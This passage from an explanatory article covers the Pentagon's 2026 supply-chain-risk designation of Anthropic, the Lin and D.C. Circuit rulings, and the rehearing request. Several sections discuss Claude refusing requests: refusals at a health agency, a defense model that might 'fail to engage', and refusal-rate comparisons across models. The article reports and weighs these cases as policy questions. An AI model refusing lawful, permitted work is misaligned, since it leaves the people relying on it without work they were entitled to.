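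While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it to outside partners in April, and later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports from around then that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy the model. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so one branch of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the rest had orders to remove the company's models.

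Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software flaws. The distinction makes some sense, since an analyst can check a flaw that Mythos reports before anyone acts on it, and a refusal delays a repair without disabling a weapon. But the distinction is hard to reconcile with a fear of hidden sabotage, because a malicious developer could do great damage with a model that inspects the government's own code.

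In a CNBC interview in November, the day after Anthropic's share listing, Michael repeated that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", which leaves room for other uses. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reports on the interview, also quotes his complaint that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. The ban he described is much broader than the two red lines Anthropic was defending by February. The press had also reported that Claude was powering Maven, which is a battlefield management system in the ordinary sense of the term.

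### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27 Lin decided most of the California case in Anthropic's favor without a trial. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this language covers secret attacks and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms, as Anthropic had.

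The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found serious faults in how the Pentagon reached its decision:

- The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. His letters to Congress contained no such discussion.
- The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
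- The factual case was a four-page memo, which Michael finished one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.
- The government's reasons changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. The government then dropped that claim, since Anthropic cannot reach a model it has delivered, and argued that a future version might contain hidden faults.

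The government accepted that Claude is technically no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining concern was distrust of Anthropic, which the memo tied partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The usage limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply-chain concern. Hegseth first raised the possibility of a designation after the dispute became public.

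Courts give the government more freedom to react to the speech of its own contractors than to the speech of ordinary citizens. Lin held that this freedom covers decisions such as ending a contract, but not a ban on all federal work and on dealings between private companies. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test for contractors' speech. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order against "any commercial activity".

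Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

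FASCSA's definition refers to "any person" rather than "an adversary". It covers the risk that this person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority considered this enough to count as manipulating Claude's design and operation.

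| Issue | Judge Lin, Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk under it? | No | Yes, on a reasonable view of the evidence |
| Did the Pentagon consider milder measures properly? | No | It could reasonably prefer a clean break |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
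| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterward was enough |

The rulings on hostile intent are compatible because the statutes use different words, and the majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive on Anthropic's part. But the rulings on the Pentagon's motive conflict. The majority pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. Lin thought the continued negotiations made the punishment look more like retaliation, since officials seemed ready to do business with Anthropic after making an example of it.

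Each court's explanation fits some of the government's actions better than others. Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term is a plausible reason to take Claude out of military systems. It doesn't explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop private companies from trading with Anthropic. The public quarrel explains those measures much better.

Henderson's dissent depended on how she read the word "manipulate". Judges often use the specific words in a list to interpret a general word at the end. A sign that bans "knives, guns and other items" from a courtroom probably doesn't ban sandwiches. Since the list in FASCSA includes sabotage and malicious functions, Henderson would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that a contractor would now have to agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated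 a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Henderson's reading is better than the majority's. According to Anthropic's later petition, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every developer arranges and controls its model's behavior through training, so the majority's definition covers almost every developer. The only real limits are then the law's other requirements, such as a significant risk and the lack of a reasonably available milder measure. Courts apply these deferentially. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the panel asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and thought that national security was a reason to resolve ambiguities in the government's favor.

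### The evidence that Claude might refuse

The majority relied on two incidents. One was evidently Claude's refusal of prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The other was a disagreement between the Pentagon and Anthropic about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through training, so a critical defense system might "fail to engage".

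Both incidents are weak evidence about the military's version of Claude. The health agency was using the commercial model. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation in a comment to a defense software vendor. It is not clear from the record whether the executive was worried about law, morality or performance. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and nobody identified any step the company took to stop it.

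Still, the worry is reasonable. Suppose a model in a missile-defense system refuses one request in 10,000. Over 10,000 requests, there is about a 63% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>), and it could come as a missile approaches. Testing can't easily rule out a refusal rate that low. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 test requests in a row without a refusal, and the tests would have to resemble real combat.

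A contract makes little difference when a model refuses a lawful order, because an officer can't argue with the model about whether the order falls within its training. The America First Policy Institute, the only group that filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or restrict a critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is the best version of the Pentagon's case because it doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is trustworthy.

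However, the concern about refusals applies to every developer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash refused the Army veterans' questions more often than Claude 4.5 Opus did, although the military versions may behave differently. If refusals were the main problem, the Pentagon would have had little reason to remove Claude and bring in models from OpenAI and Google.

The Pentagon could reply that it matters how a developer responds when its model refuses a request. A company that has accepted "any lawful use" has no ground for defending its model's refusal of a lawful request, whereas Anthropic might consider the refusal correct. That difference is real, but it concerns two uses that Anthropic had named in advance. The Pentagon could have kept Claude out of autonomous weapons and surveillance systems and still used it to summarize supply records. The majority allowed Hegseth to avoid the cost and delay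 of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time, but the Pentagon then spent months replacing Claude everywhere, which also had substantial costs.

### What the ruling means for safeguards

The D.C. Circuit's ruling means that a trained refusal can count as a security risk even if the developer means well and is open about its limits, as Anthropic had been for years. National Law Review adds that the same reasoning could apply to ordinary commercial features. A software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access, and one that can send out updates could "manipulate" its product.

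In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former officials objected that developers would respond to its exclusion by dropping safeguards. Trained refusals are among the few protections that keep working on a classified network. If a developer can lose military business because of them, it has a financial incentive to deliver a model with as few of them as possible and rely on contract terms, even though it can't check whether those terms are followed.

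This could make the armed forces less safe too. A commander would presumably want a model to refuse a forged order to bomb a hospital. The ruling doesn't forbid such refusals, and the Pentagon could ask for them by listing which requests a model must refuse and which it must never refuse, then testing for both. A refusal the Pentagon had ordered could hardly count as interference by the vendor. But the Pentagon would then decide which safeguards exist, and Anthropic's two red lines would survive only if the Pentagon agreed to them.

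Developers could also separate their civilian and military models more sharply, keeping refusals in the civilian versions and almost none in the military ones. This would limit the damage to civilian safety, but it would remove the safeguards where mistakes are most likely to kill people.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes its four arguments:

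- The majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor.
- Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that FASCSA normally requires.
- The ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on due process.
- The panel ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

The due process argument looks particularly strong. On August 18, the same court had ruled for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had publicly listed as a Chinese military company. It held that, without a specific need for urgency, the government must show such a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. Anthropic, an American company, got no such opportunity. FASCSA lets officials act first when there is an "urgent national security interest", and Hegseth invoked that exception. But Michael's email of March 4, written the day after Hegseth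 had found the matter urgent, makes the urgency hard to believe.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The government opposed Anthropic's rehearing request on November 18. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, it argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. That argument is hard to accept because the majority's definition could cover many suppliers.

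In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, and full-court rehearings are rare. The rehearing request was still pending in late November, so the FASCSA designation remains in force.

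### What Anthropic lost and gained

Anthropic lost its agreement with the Pentagon and its place in other contractors' military work. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. The venture firm 1789 Capital, which is associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

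Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this forecast while seeking a court order, and the forecast assumed that Lin's injunction would end. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic now says it has lost billions in missed business. No court has put a figure on the loss.

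Anthropic nevertheless more than tripled in value between February and its share listing in November. The D.C. Circuit cited an earlier part of this rise as a reason to doubt that the designation had harmed the company's reputation. Lin was more careful, noting that her injunction had blocked the broadest measures since March. Anthropic's growth shows that it could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but leaves open whether it could have survived a ban on trade with every military contractor.

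Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, former Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. The support from competitors' employees is notable because their companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, though the supporters as a whole are not a sample of public opinion.

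Steptoe notes that, as of mid-October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly, so the ban reaches companies through individual contracts and requests to certify that they don't use Claude. The ban covers work done "as part of the performance of the contract", but it is unclear whether that includes, for example, accounting software with Claude built in. Some contractors may find it easier to drop Anthropic altogether, which would give the designation a wider effect than the law requires.

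### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" on the day the government excluded Anthropic, and other companies later signed agreements for "lawful operational use". But on March 2, three days after Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power", the Pentagon agreed to add a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance to OpenAI's contract. The ban's wording was broader than Anthropic's red line.

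The Pentagon was therefore willing to put a surveillance limit in writing. It could argue that under OpenAI's limit the law still determines what is allowed, while Anthropic wanted limits that went beyond the law. But if this was the main disagreement, better drafting might have resolved it, and Michael's "very close" email suggests he thought so too.

OpenAI still describes its limits in absolute terms. In a July statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said its Pentagon contracts do not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions". The published contract language is weaker, particularly on weapons. Anthropic's punishment therefore did not stop OpenAI from publicly claiming red lines, but OpenAI had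 first accepted the term that Anthropic refused.

### What one case can show about deterrence

Developers negotiating with the Pentagon now know from Anthropic's case that refusing its terms can get them blacklisted, that officials may act before a court can stop them, and that an appeals court may uphold the blacklisting. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, reports that the D.C. Circuit's ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. If it does, the public may hear less about future disagreements over military AI.

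It is much harder to show that the exclusion changed what other developers agreed to. Hegseth said on February 24, before Anthropic had been punished, that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Those vendors may have accepted "any lawful use" because they wanted the business or agreed with the principle. OpenAI signed so soon after the exclusion that most of the negotiating probably came before it.

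Anthropic was also unusual in that it could afford to refuse, because most of its customers were civilians. Suppose two developers each see a 30% chance that they will lose all their military work if they insist on a red line. One earns 5% of its revenue from that work and the other earns 60%. The expected loss is 1.5% of revenue for the first and 18% for the second, which might go bankrupt if it lost that work. A startup that sells mainly to the armed forces would therefore be far easier to deter, and it might give way so early in the negotiations that nobody outside would know it had objected.

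Researchers could learn more by comparing military AI contracts from before and after February 27, and by testing whether the models delivered since then refuse fewer requests. But for now, the contracts are mostly secret and the models run on classified networks.
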